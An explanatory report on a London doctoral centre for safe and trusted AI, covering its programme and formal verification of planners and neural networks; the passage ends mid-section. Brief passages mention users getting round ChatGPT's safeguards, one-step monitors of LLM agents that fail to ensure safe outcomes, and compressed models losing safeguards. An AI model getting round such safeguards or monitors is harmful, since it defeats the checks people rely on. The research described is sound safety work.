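# The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI at King's College London and Imperial College London

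## What is the centre, and what do its students do for four years?

The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence (STAI CDT) is a four-year PhD programme in London, led by King's College London with Imperial College London. Its students work on making AI systems safe and trustworthy, mostly using symbolic AI, which represents knowledge explicitly as logic, rules or plans and reasons over it. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that includes the country's seven research councils, paid for five yearly intakes from 2019. *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence (STAI)*, an entry in the research centre directory Mapping the Arts and Humanities, still listed the centre as active in October 2026.

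The STAI CDT considers a system safe when someone can provide "some assurance about the correctness of its behaviour", though how much assurance is enough remains open. It considers a system trustworthy when the average user can have well-placed confidence in it and its decisions. An overview from December 2019, King's College London's *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe & Trusted AI*, counted a system as trusted if the average user could have confidence in it, a test that a persuasive but unreliable system might also pass. The later addition of "well-placed" rules out such a system.

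### The 2019 funding round

A Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT) is a British way of funding PhDs in groups. Each autumn, a CDT admits a cohort of students, named by its year of entry, and trains them together on one broad theme while each writes a separate thesis. In a traditional PhD, a student joins a supervisor and works largely alone on one project.

On 21 February 2019 the government named 16 new centres for AI at 14 universities, following an industry review led by the computer scientist Dame Wendy Hall. UKRI put in £100 million, according to Times Higher Education's *UK government names 16 AI doctoral training centres* (2019). Partners such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Rolls-Royce added £78 million and the universities £23 million. The magazine expected 1,000 students over five years, while UKRI's *How we work in artificial intelligence* gives around 1,000 over eight years. Both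 figures fit a timetable in which students enter over five autumns and the last intake studies for four years. Several of the centres focus on AI in a particular field, such as healthcare, music or environmental risk. Judging by the titles, only the University of Bath's centre, in accountable, responsible and transparent AI, has a theme close to that of the STAI CDT.

The centre's grant reference is EP/S023356/1. UKRI's overview gives the £100 million total for the round but not each centre's share. Split equally among the sixteen centres, that would be £6.25 million each. King's College London (2019), in *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI*, planned for around 65 students over the centre's lifetime, and a proportional share for 65 of the round's 1,000 students would be £6.5 million. The award was probably near these figures, before any contribution from partners or the two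 universities.

### Directors and cohorts

Michael Luck, a professor of computer science at King's, was the founding director, and Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial was his deputy. STAI CDT's *People* lists Natalia Criado, Daniele Magazzeni, Fariba Sadri and Francesca Toni as founding co-directors. Elizabeth Black of King's had also been a co-director since 2019 and ran the training programme. In April 2023 STAI CDT (2023) announced that Luck was leaving for the University of Sussex and that Black would succeed him. Lomuscio stepped down at the same time, and Alessandra Russo, also of Imperial, replaced him. By July 2025 the deputy was Francesco Belardinelli, another Imperial academic. An independent advisory board advises on the centre's direction. Its nine members include Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales and David Aha of the US Naval Research Laboratory.

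The centre's annual intakes were small but grew, and its five cohorts total at least 66 students, almost exactly the number King's had planned. Eleven students arrived in October 2020 (STAI CDT, *UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI Welcomes its Second Cohort*, 2020), 14 in 2022 (STAI CDT, *UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI Welcomes its fourth cohort*, 2022) and 20 in 2023 (STAI CDT, *UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI Welcomes its fifth cohort*, 2023). The figures for the other two years come from student profiles. The STAI CDT has posted 11 for the 2019 cohort and, on a separate page, ten for the 2021 cohort. These are minimum figures because some students may not have supplied a profile.

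However, that total may include students with different funders. Meroño Peñuela (2021) advertised about 12 funded places at the centre for September 2022, and Meroño Peñuela (2022) advertised 12 for October 2023. The 2023 intake was eight larger than the number advertised. Affiliated students could account for the difference, but the welcome notice does not break down the intake by funder.

An affiliated student is a PhD student funded from elsewhere who joins the cohort and takes part in its training. The centre calls these students "aligned", a term unrelated here to AI alignment. The 2024 admissions page, STAI CDT's *Apply Now*, offered at least four studentships for affiliated students, all at King's, and described their experience as very similar to that of students on the centre's own grant. UKRI's five funded intakes had ended by then. UKRI's *Summary of Successful Outline Proposals*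 (2023) lists a bid by Black for a successor centre, STaR-AI, and King's College London now runs its own doctoral programme under that name.

### The ideas behind the projects

Patrick Henriksen, of the 2019 cohort, came to work on the verification of neural networks. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple arithmetic units, with numerical weights on the connections between them. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, determines the network's rules by comparing its outputs with the desired ones on many examples and adjusting the weights until the errors shrink. The trained network may classify images very well, but the reason for any single answer is spread across thousands or billions of numbers. A large language model is a very big neural network trained on text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on models of this kind that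 have been trained further.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, or a model of it, meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. For a network that reads road signs, a specification might be that if no pixel in a given picture of a stop sign changes by more than 2 per cent of its range, the network still answers "stop". "The sign reader should be reliable" is too vague, because nobody could say exactly when it is false. Testing the network on ten thousand altered pictures doesn't show for certain how it will read the next one, whereas a proof covers every alteration within the 2 per cent limit. The proof doesn't cover larger changes, which mud on the sign or a new camera angle may cause.

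Henrik Åslund, who started in the same year, chose a problem in reinforcement learning. In this method, a program called an agent tries an action, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible over time. The agent has to try an unfamiliar action to find out what it does, and on a real road or factory floor some of those trials would do damage. Åslund wanted to use verification techniques to tell safe ways of exploring from unsafe ones.

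Neural networks and reinforcement learning are both data-driven, meaning their behaviour comes from examples or experience. In symbolic AI, knowledge is written down in readable form. A rule such as "a parcel over 30 kilograms needs two people to lift it" can be stored as a statement, and a reasoning procedure works out what follows from it. Someone who disagrees with the conclusion can look up the rule and dispute it. The centre's early documents call this approach "model-based AI". Many projects involve both approaches. Sophia Kalanovska, for example, set out to find logical rules that accurately represent a neural network's behaviour and can then explain it. Under its admissions guidance, the centre also accepts proposals in machine learning, provided that applicants are explicit about the symbolic components and how these make the AI safer or more trustworthy.

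Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, especially as the systems become more capable. Matt MacDermott, of the 2021 cohort, described it as creating agents "that act in accordance with our values". One difficulty, which was the starting point for Alex Jackson's project, is that humans are not always consistent, so a system meant to respect human values has no fixed target. Jazon Szabo, also in the first cohort, asked how an AI agent might reason about values as humans do.

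### From application to thesis

This section follows Szabo's time at the centre to describe the programme, and uses other students as examples for the stages where less is on record.

Under the 2024 rules, applicants ranked up to three advertised projects, or proposed a new one, and wrote three to four pages on their first choice. An interview of up to an hour followed, sometimes with a scientific paper to read or a problem to solve. The centre normally expected a first-class degree in computer science or a related subject, but did not require programming skills as such. International students could make up at most 30 per cent of a cohort. Successful applicants received four years of tuition fees and a tax-free stipend, which the centre expected to be £21,237 for 2024–25. They also received an allowance for research costs and conferences, likely to be at least £2,500 a year.

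Students register at the university that employs their main supervisor, and that university awards the degree. Students at both universities share the same training, which STAI CDT's *PhD programme* divides into technical skills, responsible research and innovation, and transferable skills such as public engagement and entrepreneurship. Responsible research and innovation means asking, while the work is under way, whom a technology will affect and whether it should change as a result.

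In the 2020 cohort's first-year timetable, the first semester included training in equality, diversity and inclusion, a five-part series on model-based techniques for safe and trusted AI, and an introduction to the group project. The second semester included a journal club, where students discuss published papers, and the training in responsible research. Seminars and masterclasses ran alongside these. The centre also provides training in the philosophy and ethics of AI, and students can add options from either university to their compulsory modules.

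First-year students must complete the group project with an industrial partner, looking for a part of the partner's operations that symbolic techniques could make safer or more trustworthy. Szabo's cohort worked with Royal Mail on the automatic suggestions for changing a route when a motorway closes. The students asked how AI and telemetry (data that vehicles send back as they travel) could make those suggestions more trustworthy (STAI CDT, 2020). Royal Mail staff came to King's to explain the problem, and students visited delivery offices in Camden. After the pandemic began, the students finished the work and presented it online. Szabo valued seeing what kinds of problem a company spends its resources on. In the centre's own notice, published in June 2020, Alexander Green, a senior data scientist at Royal Mail, credited the students with "original research we wouldn't have had time to complete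 ourselves". It was then too early to know whether Royal Mail would use the students' suggestions.

The first annual retreat took place the following month, also online. According to the STAI CDT, it included student presentations, a social event and a consultation on the programme's first year. Later retreats have lasted two days and been held away from the universities. The STAI CDT counted 41 students at the 2023 retreat, out of at least 46 who had entered by then, and 52 in 2024, when affiliated students also came. Attendance was good, given that the students' day-to-day research has little in common. Some students chose the programme for this community. Alex Rader, who joined in 2022, looked forward to building one and expected the regular meetings to improve the research.

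The centre also holds a regular three-day summer school in July, which outsiders can attend. In *Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence 2021*, Miles (2021), a visiting PhD student from another doctoral centre, Horizon, described tutorials by leading academics and a session on industrial applications by experts from the telecommunications company BT. STAI CDT's *Safe and Trusted AI Summer School* records over 60 participants at Imperial in 2025, some from Europe and the United States. The centre organised that year's school with another CDT from the 2019 round, which focuses on machine intelligence in nano-electronic devices.

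The programme also includes a hackathon, a short, intensive contest in which teams build solutions to challenges that the centre develops with industrial partners. Students also enter outside hackathons. Stephen Asiedu, an affiliated student, was on a winning team at a two-day event that the technology company Fetch.ai ran at Imperial. The drug maker Moderna had set the team a problem about vaccine hesitancy (STAI CDT, *Stephen Asiedu part of winning multidisciplinary AI hackathon team tackling vaccine hesitancy*, 2024).

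The centre advertises internships with its partners and other organisations, but it does not promise every student one. A common route is the Enrichment Scheme at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The scheme takes PhD students for part of their degree. Anna Gausen and Madeleine Waller took part in 2023–24, and Elfia Bezou-Vrakatseli and Andrei-Bogdan Balcau in 2024–25.

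Students do all this alongside their thesis research. By 2023 Szabo was running a reading group on AI ethics with Mackenzie Jorgensen, from the 2020 cohort. Soon afterwards, Szabo was one of seven students with papers accepted for AAAI 2024 or AAMAS 2024, two leading AI conferences. Students finish the programme by defending a thesis before examiners. Henriksen was the first to do so, in 2023, with *Robust Neural Networks: Verification, Training, and Repair*.

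### What the partners contribute

The centre says industry has committed more than £1 million in funding. Partners' contributions averaged nearly £5 million per centre across the 2019 round, but the two figures may not be comparable, since such totals often include staff time and equipment. STAI CDT's *Partnerships* distinguishes partners who sponsor a particular research project from those who support training and cohort activities.

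Besides its session at the summer school, BT shared the cost of one studentship for 2024 with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, one of UKRI's seven councils. The holder would get the usual stipend plus £2,000 a year, and the chance of a work placement at BT. Only applicants with home fee status could apply. Other partners supply problems for the group project and the hackathon, deliver training, or take students on placement. They also had a say in the design of the training programme.

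The centre holds a yearly showcase where students meet possible partners and employers. On 10 June 2026, second- and third-year students presented posters and live demonstrations. STAI CDT (2026) reported that over 200 industry partners attended, though the event shared its venue and date with the wider showcase of the King's informatics department. Akchunya Chanchal won the poster prize for work on how AI systems that classify images reach their decisions. Some of the highest-scoring models decided in a more rigid or narrow way than weaker ones, so a buyer who looked only at the scores could choose badly. Chanchal enjoyed explaining the work in technical detail to some visitors and as a business case to others.

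Six weeks earlier, from 28 to 30 April, students from the same two years had taken part in a sandpit, a workshop where researchers who may not have worked together before devise new projects in a short time. The theme was AI safety in the communications sector. Outside experts opened the event by describing research gaps and practical problems (STAI CDT, 2026). The students then formed their own teams and spent two days on proposals. They had to consider responsible innovation and equality, and judge whether their idea could become a viable project.

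Several teams looked at harm to vulnerable people, especially the young, from chatbots and from recommendation algorithms that keep showing users more of what they already agree with. Another team chose a narrower engineering problem, the compression of AI applications to run on phones. The smaller version may behave differently from the original or lose some of its safeguards, so a safety check on the full-sized system is not enough. Each team pitched to a panel of judges that included a representative of Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. The panel judged plans, because three days is enough to find a good question and sketch a method, but testing whether a compressed model keeps its safeguards would be a research project in itself.

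## Why did the centre build its programme on symbolic AI?

The case for symbolic AI depends partly on how much assurance a safe system needs. Under the centre's official definition, a safe system needs only some assurance that its behaviour is correct, which a long record of successful tests might provide. In *Reimagining AI Futures*, the centre's director, Black, sets a higher standard, calling an AI system safe when there are formal, technical guarantees that it will behave as intended and won't violate safety constraints. Only a proof can give that kind of guarantee, and a proof needs a precise description of the system, which is what symbolic AI starts from.

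### From "model-based" to "symbolic"

In February 2019 King's College London described trusted systems as ones whose decisions, and the reasons for them, people can have confidence in. Its overview that December dropped the reasons and mentioned only the average user's confidence in the system and its decision making. Meroño Peñuela was still recruiting with that wording in November 2021. By May 2022 a new advert from Meroño Peñuela used the phrase "well-placed confidence", which the centre has kept. The change is relevant to the choice of method because confidence is well placed only if somebody can check the grounds for it.

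The name of the approach changed less consistently. Toni (2020), in *At least 12 PhD studentships available*, advertised a programme in symbolic AI, but Meroño Peñuela's 2021 advert still used "model-based", and STAI CDT still lists training in "model-based techniques". The argument for the approach hardly changed. An early description of the centre by King's College London includes the words "Models can be verified", which became "Explicit models can be verified" in UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI's *Training the next generation of experts*. The centre doesn't appear to have explained the change, but a likely reason is that most people in AI had come to use "model" for a trained neural network, which is nearly the opposite of what the centre meant.

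### The argument on a floor of six cells

The centre uses "model" to mean a written description of the situations a system can be in and what can happen next in each. A person can inspect it, and a program can check it against a specification. If the check fails, the description shows where, so an engineer knows what to correct and a user can get an explanation.

Take a delivery robot on a floor of six cells, numbered 1 to 3 along the top row and 4 to 6 along the bottom, so that cell 4 lies below cell 1. The robot starts in cell 1 with a parcel for cell 6. Cell 3 is the top of a staircase. The floor in cell 2 is slippery, and a robot that tries to turn down towards cell 5 may slide into cell 3 instead. Two versions of its program give these moves:

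| Robot is in | Next cell, first program | Next cell, corrected program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 or 3 | 5 or 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |

Temporal logic can express rules such as "never enter cell 3" because it adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The operator G means "at every moment from now on", and F means "at some moment, now or later". If s stands for "the robot is in cell 3" and ¬ means "not", the rule is G ¬s.

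Model checking is an exhaustive search for a run that breaks the formula. For this rule, the checker works out which cells the robot can reach. Under the first program, it starts with cell 1, adds cell 2, and then adds cells 5 and 3. Cell 3 is forbidden, so the checker stops and returns the run 1, 2, 3 as a counterexample. If the robot slides only once in a thousand trips, a hundred test drives would miss this fault nine times out of ten.

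The engineer can see from the counterexample what went wrong and change one line of the table so that the robot moves from cell 1 to cell 4. The search now collects cells 1, 4, 5 and 6, then ends because the robot's only move from cell 6 is to stay there. Cell 3 isn't in the collection, so the robot will never enter it.

A robot that never leaves cell 1 also obeys G ¬s, so the engineer needs a second formula, F d, where d stands for "the robot is in cell 6". The corrected program satisfies it in three moves. A planner can also start with both formulas and search for a route that satisfies them. King's College London described the results of planning as "correct by construction". Lang2LTL, a system covered in *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), translates navigation commands into temporal logic for this kind of planner.

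### What a proof leaves out

Suppose a cleaner polishes cell 5, so the robot can now slide from there up to cell 2 and on to the stairs. The proof is still mathematically valid, but the table no longer describes the floor correctly. Learning doesn't necessarily fix such an error. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) considers an agent that can form only wrong models of its surroundings. Its way of choosing actions may pass verification and still be catastrophic, and the agent may settle into the harmful behaviour instead of learning to avoid it.

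The number of possible states is another difficulty. Ten robots on the same six cells have 6¹⁰ joint positions, about 60 million, if they can share a cell. Twenty doors that may each be open or shut raise the number of states above 60 trillion. Model checkers can handle many states together without listing each one, but with growth like this the number eventually becomes too large for them. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of an American workshop, calls the scalability problems of formal verification serious. It adds that verification often can't deal with properties that concern meaning, because they usually have no mathematical form. Whether an answer is misleading would be one such property.

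A trained network has no readable table. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large to verify usefully. A verifier also can't treat the parameters as exact real numbers, because computers round them and the rounding causes bugs. Explicit models can be hard to understand too. A mortgage applicant could inspect a system of fifty thousand rules and still learn little about why they were refused.

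Researchers have three main ways to deal with neural networks whose reasoning nobody can read. One is to verify the network itself, which is possible because its arithmetic is completely defined and so allows proofs about it. Imperial College London's *Machines we can trust, learn from and collaborate with* describes how Alessio Lomuscio's group at Imperial pursues such guarantees for safety-critical systems.

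Another approach leaves the network unchanged and checks the actions it proposes, as shielding does for learning agents. RoboGuard, also covered in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, uses a trusted language model to turn safety rules into temporal logic, then builds a controller that reconciles those rules with a possibly malicious plan. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on AI agents built on language models, found that monitoring during operation was the only approach with demonstrated use in production. Its guarantees cover only one or a few steps ahead. In one of the studies, intercepting most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks. This can happen in the grid example, where a checker that looks one step ahead allows the robot into cell 2 because the cell itself is safe. The checker then has to block the only move out,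 which might end on the stairs, so the robot is stuck and can't deliver its parcel.

Black favours hybrids of data-driven and symbolic AI, in the hope of building systems that work at scale and that people can still verify. The centre's interest in hybrids goes back to its first year, when it hosted a talk on neural-symbolic computing, and they later formed part of its 2023 bid for new funding. In a hybrid delivery robot, a neural network might recognise a staircase in a camera image while a symbolic planner chose the route. A proof would cover the planner but not the recognition. That gap may be hard to close because people often can't program the methods they use to recognise things. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist, who can usually program a method for steering a rocket but not the method they use to recognise their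 own mother.

So the 2019 argument is strongest for planners and rule-based systems, whose models are explicit from the start. For the neural networks behind most current AI, it is more a reason to do research than a ready method.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

Five years after the centre's launch, a group including some of the best-known researchers in AI made a similar case for much more powerful systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposed that developers equip such systems with three components. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the AI meets the specification relative to the model. In the grid example, these are the table, the formula G ¬s and the exhaustive search. The evidence may be a full proof or only an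 upper limit on the probability of a violation.

The paper argues against relying on tests because testers can miss serious failures, as they did with ChatGPT, whose users got round its safety measures within a day of release. It also cites the history of bridge engineering, in which about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade.

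Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models and specifications by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The scale for world models runs from having no world model, through a learned simulator that nobody can interpret, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Hand-written rules for limited properties, such as "never enter cell 3", are at level 3 of the specification scale. Level 7 would be a complete statement of everything humans might want, in every context.

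Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This guarantee accounts for the model's errors, but it may be weak. With an error probability of one in a thousand per step, the lower bound is 99 per cent over ten steps and 37 per cent over a thousand.

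Hatfield-Dodds thinks the scheme only shifts the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough, and would rather put the effort into asking directly what could go wrong. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model doesn't have to be exact. It can overestimate what might happen, as long as it includes everything that could. The entry "5 or 3" in the table does this by allowing for the slide without giving its probability.

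Such caution can make the table less informative. An engineer who doesn't know which cells are slippery could write "or any neighbouring cell" into every line. The table would then be true of any floor, but the robot's possible positions would soon include the stairs, so the engineer could prove nothing useful. In the comments on Ammann's essay, a critic who had attended the workshop where the group drafted its paper similarly dismissed the idea that overestimates could be both sound and informative.

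The two sides also disagreed over a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove each sequence safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds said this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, responded that the machine would only need to check each sequence against a list of approved ones, which a biosafety board might draw up. A machine could plausibly prove that a sequence is on the list, but the board would have to make the biological judgement, and the proof would not ensure safety if the board had approved a harmful sequence.

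Ammann accepts that the approach fits problems such as electrical grids and supply chains, where the science is solid, but not chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. The comparison with bridges supports this, since bridge engineers had a good theory of loads and materials to work from.

### ARIA's change of plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has put £59 million into this line of work. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the 2024 paper's first author, and runs until the end of 2027. It originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that checks its outputs before they take effect.

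Ammann has since become the programme's director. In ARIA's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann explains that AI has advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI to tools that let fleets of ordinary AI agents produce verified software and designs, and made cybersecurity the first area of application. *Safeguarded AI* adds that events had disproved the earlier hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

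Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because researchers can model a program much more accurately than a street. There is also a precedent in seL4, the small core of an operating system. Researchers proved it correct, and it withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But the work of proving software correct grew too quickly with the size of the software.

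### When AI writes the proofs

That difficulty is shrinking. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) the next day, after several independent checks.

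Anyone can check such a proof without trusting whoever found it. In the grid example, the set of cells 1, 4, 5 and 6 serves as a certificate. Anyone can confirm from the table that it contains the starting cell, that no move leads out of it, and that it excludes cell 3. This check is quick even if the search for the set was long. Ammann wants AI to find similar certificates for systems such as a power grid controlled by a neural network, which has too many states for older techniques. A proof can also cover infinitely many cases without listing them, as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would. The explosion of states is therefore a weaker objection to the centre's approach than it was in 2019.

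Specifications haven't become easier to the same degree. Bernhard Riemann supplied the statement, and mathematicians agreed on its meaning long before anyone could prove it. Somebody still has to decide what to prove about a robot in a crowded corridor. AI can draft a specification, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that translations from ordinary language into formal specifications usually have correct grammar but much less often have the correct meaning.

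On the grid, such a translation might turn "never enter cell 3" into F ¬s instead of G ¬s. The formula is grammatical, but it means only that the robot is outside cell 3 at some moment. Every robot that starts in cell 1 satisfies it, including the one that slides down the stairs, and Lean would accept a proof of it. Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. ARIA is therefore also paying for tools that help people audit both, for example by showing them edge cases and counterexamples before they rely on the proof.

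## What can its students prove about a neural network?

The centre's students who verify neural networks mostly work on one property, local robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. They have proved it for image classifiers with tens of thousands of units, though often only for changes too small to see. Some also train networks to make the proofs easier, or study larger changes such as blur and rotation.

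### Local robustness

A classifier takes an input x, such as a list of pixel brightnesses, and computes one score per class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Write f_t(x) for the score of class t, and let c be the answer for x. The network is locally robust at x, within a distance ε, if

f_c(x′) > f_t(x′) for every other class t and every input x′ whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε.

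The pixels may change independently, so the permitted inputs fill a box around x. An x′ in the box that breaks the inequality is a counterexample. There are too many x′ to test them all. A small greyscale picture of 28 by 28 has 784 pixels, and if each may stay the same or move one brightness level up or down, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ pictures to test, a number with 375 digits.

### Bounds and cases

Most networks in this work use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, z). A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Without these units, the network would reduce to one linear formula that would be easy to check.

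Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = 1 − ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1).

The claim to prove is that y is never negative. The simplest method calculates a lower and an upper bound at each step. Both x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 lie in [−1, 1], so each ReLU outputs a value in [0, 1]. Subtracting both outputs from 1 puts y in [−1, 1]. That range includes negative numbers, so these bounds do not prove the claim.

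The bounds are correct but loose. The output y could reach −1 only if both ReLUs gave 1 at once, which would require x1 to exceed x2 and x2 to exceed x1. Plain intervals don't record that the two units depend on the same inputs.

Splitting into cases recovers it. If x1 is at least x2, the second ReLU gives 0 and the first gives x1 − x2, so y = 1 − (x1 − x2), which lies in [0, 1]. If x2 is at least x1, the same argument with the inputs swapped gives [0, 1] again. The two cases cover every input, which proves the claim.

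Within each case every ReLU is linear, so no approximation is needed. One split is enough for both units here because one difference is the negative of the other, but a network with N ReLUs may need up to 2ᴺ cases, or about 281 trillion for 48 units.

Verifiers therefore try to tighten the bounds before they split. Symbolic interval propagation carries formulas in the inputs through the network in place of plain numbers. If a unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the ReLU's output lies between two parallel lines:

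u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

In the example l is −1 and u is 1, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2. Putting it in place of both ReLUs gives

y ≥ 1 − (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 − (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 0.

The inputs cancel, and the claim follows without a split. This rarely works for larger networks, because the two lines are half a unit apart and that gap remains. When x1 equals x2, for example, y is exactly 1, but the lines only place it between 0 and 1. In a deep network, the later layers multiply and add up such gaps until the verifier has to split.

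### Henriksen's two verifiers

Much of Patrick Henriksen's doctoral work was about reducing the number of splits. He and Lomuscio presented a verifier called VeriNet in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, at a European AI conference in 2020. The centre's grant paid for part of the work, but the method goes back to Henriksen's 2019 master's thesis, which has the same title and was also done at Imperial.

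VeriNet first computes symbolic bounds on the scores. If they rule out every wrong class, the network is robust at that input. If they don't, a linear-programming solver, which finds values that satisfy a set of linear constraints, looks for an input that the network could misclassify under those bounds. The bounds are loose, so VeriNet runs this input through the real network to check. If the network classifies it correctly, VeriNet moves the input in small steps in the direction that most favours the wrong class. It splits a unit only if this search also fails. It picks the unit whose gap adds most to the uncertainty in the scores, then starts again on each branch.

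Given enough time, this procedure settles any verification question about a ReLU network. VeriNet also handles sigmoid and tanh units, which are smoother. Its proofs for those are valid too, but it may never reach an answer.

Henriksen and Lomuscio compared VeriNet with Neurify, an earlier verifier of the same type, on three networks that recognise handwritten digits. The networks had 48, 100 and 1,024 ReLUs, and the test comprised 1,350 questions with a limit of one hour each. VeriNet found every known counterexample in under a second, while Neurify ran out of time on several. Almost all of that advantage came from the search for counterexamples. When the network was robust and the proof needed splitting, VeriNet was mostly about ten times faster. Both tools ran out of time on 81 questions.

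The largest network in the paper had 56,384 ReLUs and sorted small colour photographs into ten classes, with 85.56 per cent accuracy. To the researchers' knowledge, no complete method had verified a larger one. They tried 50 images at each of five values of ε, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255:

| Largest change to a pixel (ε) | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
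| 0.05 | 49 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 43 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 37 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 13 | 37 |
| 1 | 0 | 23 | 27 |

The proofs cover changes only up to a limit between a fifth and a half of one brightness level. An ordinary image file stores whole levels, so it couldn't record a change that small. The result was an advance in scale, but it gave little assurance about any picture the network might process in use. VeriNet also didn't account for rounding in computer arithmetic, which Hatfield-Dodds later raised as an objection to verifying networks at all.

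A year later, Henriksen and Lomuscio's *DEEPSPLIT* improved on how their VeriNet chose which unit to split. VeriNet ranked units by their direct effect on the final scores, and DeepSplit added their indirect effect through later units. Splitting an early unit narrows the range of inputs that reach later units, which brings the later units' bounding lines closer together and may make some of those units linear without being split. DeepSplit estimates how much of the gap between each later unit's lines a split would remove, and adds this to the early unit's rank.

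The tests used seven networks from a 2020 verification competition, with half an hour per question. DeepSplit was 90 times faster than VeriNet on fully connected networks, where every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. It was about 12 times faster on convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image. ERAN, a rival tool, proved more of the convolutional cases robust than DeepSplit (251 versus 240) but found far fewer counterexamples (3 versus 42).

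Henriksen and Lomuscio also switched off one improvement at a time when testing their method on a digit-recognition network with two layers of 256 units. The full method solved 75 cases in 31.6 seconds. Without the indirect effect, it solved the same 75 in 430 seconds and explored about twenty times as many branches. A network of that size could require 2⁵¹² branches, but the full method explored 8,643. Good choices about where to split can avoid the exponential worst case on many questions, though nobody can tell in advance which ones.

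### Training and repair

A developer can also change the network to make it easier to verify. Henriksen, Francesco Leofante and Lomuscio replaced standard ReLUs, which return 0 for a negative input, with parametric ones, which multiply it by a slope a learned in training. For an input between l and u, the gap between the bounding lines shrinks from −ul/(u − l) to (1 − a) times that amount. With l = −1, u = 1 and a = 0.5, it falls from a half to a quarter. At a = 1 the gap vanishes, but the unit is then linear, and a network of such units can learn only linear rules.

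Training therefore has to balance accuracy against ease of proof. The researchers added a penalty that pushes the units towards smaller gaps, as they explained in SAIL Group's *SAIL (formerly VAS) Group has a paper on verification-friendly networks accepted*, an interview with their research group at Imperial. They could combine it with adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs altered to fool it. According to STAI CDT's *Patrick Henriksen presents paper, ‘Verification-friendly Networks’* (2023), the resulting networks took significantly less computation to verify, which made it possible to verify larger ones.

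Another of Henriksen's 2023 papers dealt with bias fields, which are smooth changes in brightness across an image, as when one side of a scan comes out lighter than the other. Such a change can alter many pixels by a large amount, so it falls outside any small box. STAI CDT's *Patrick Henriksen presents his paper* (2023) reports that, in experiments, networks trained with the new method resisted bias fields better and lost only a little accuracy.

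Henriksen's thesis also proposed a method of repair, which corrects a network's unwanted behaviour after training, according to STAI CDT (2023). A developer who has found a counterexample still needs to fix the fault, which is harder than correcting the grid robot's table because adjusting a network's weights to correct one answer may change others.

### Tighter bounds, blur, rotation and trees

Benedikt Brückner, of the 2021 cohort, worked with Jianglin Lan and Lomuscio on tightening the bounds. They used semidefinite programming, a more powerful relative of linear programming that can represent how pairs of units vary together. Plain intervals lose this information in the worked example. The team added further linear constraints and combined the method with splitting. According to STAI CDT's *Benedikt Brückner presents paper focused on tight neural network verification* (2023), they proved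 that their approximations were tighter than the best existing ones, and in their experiments the method verified a larger share of inputs than its competitors. Tighter bounds mean fewer splits, but semidefinite programs generally take longer to solve, so the gain depends on whether the time saved by splitting less exceeds the extra solving time.

Brückner has also worked on convolutional perturbations, such as blur, which replace each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. For a given picture, one can write a blur of strength t as

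new pixel = (1 − t) · old pixel + t · neighbourhood average.

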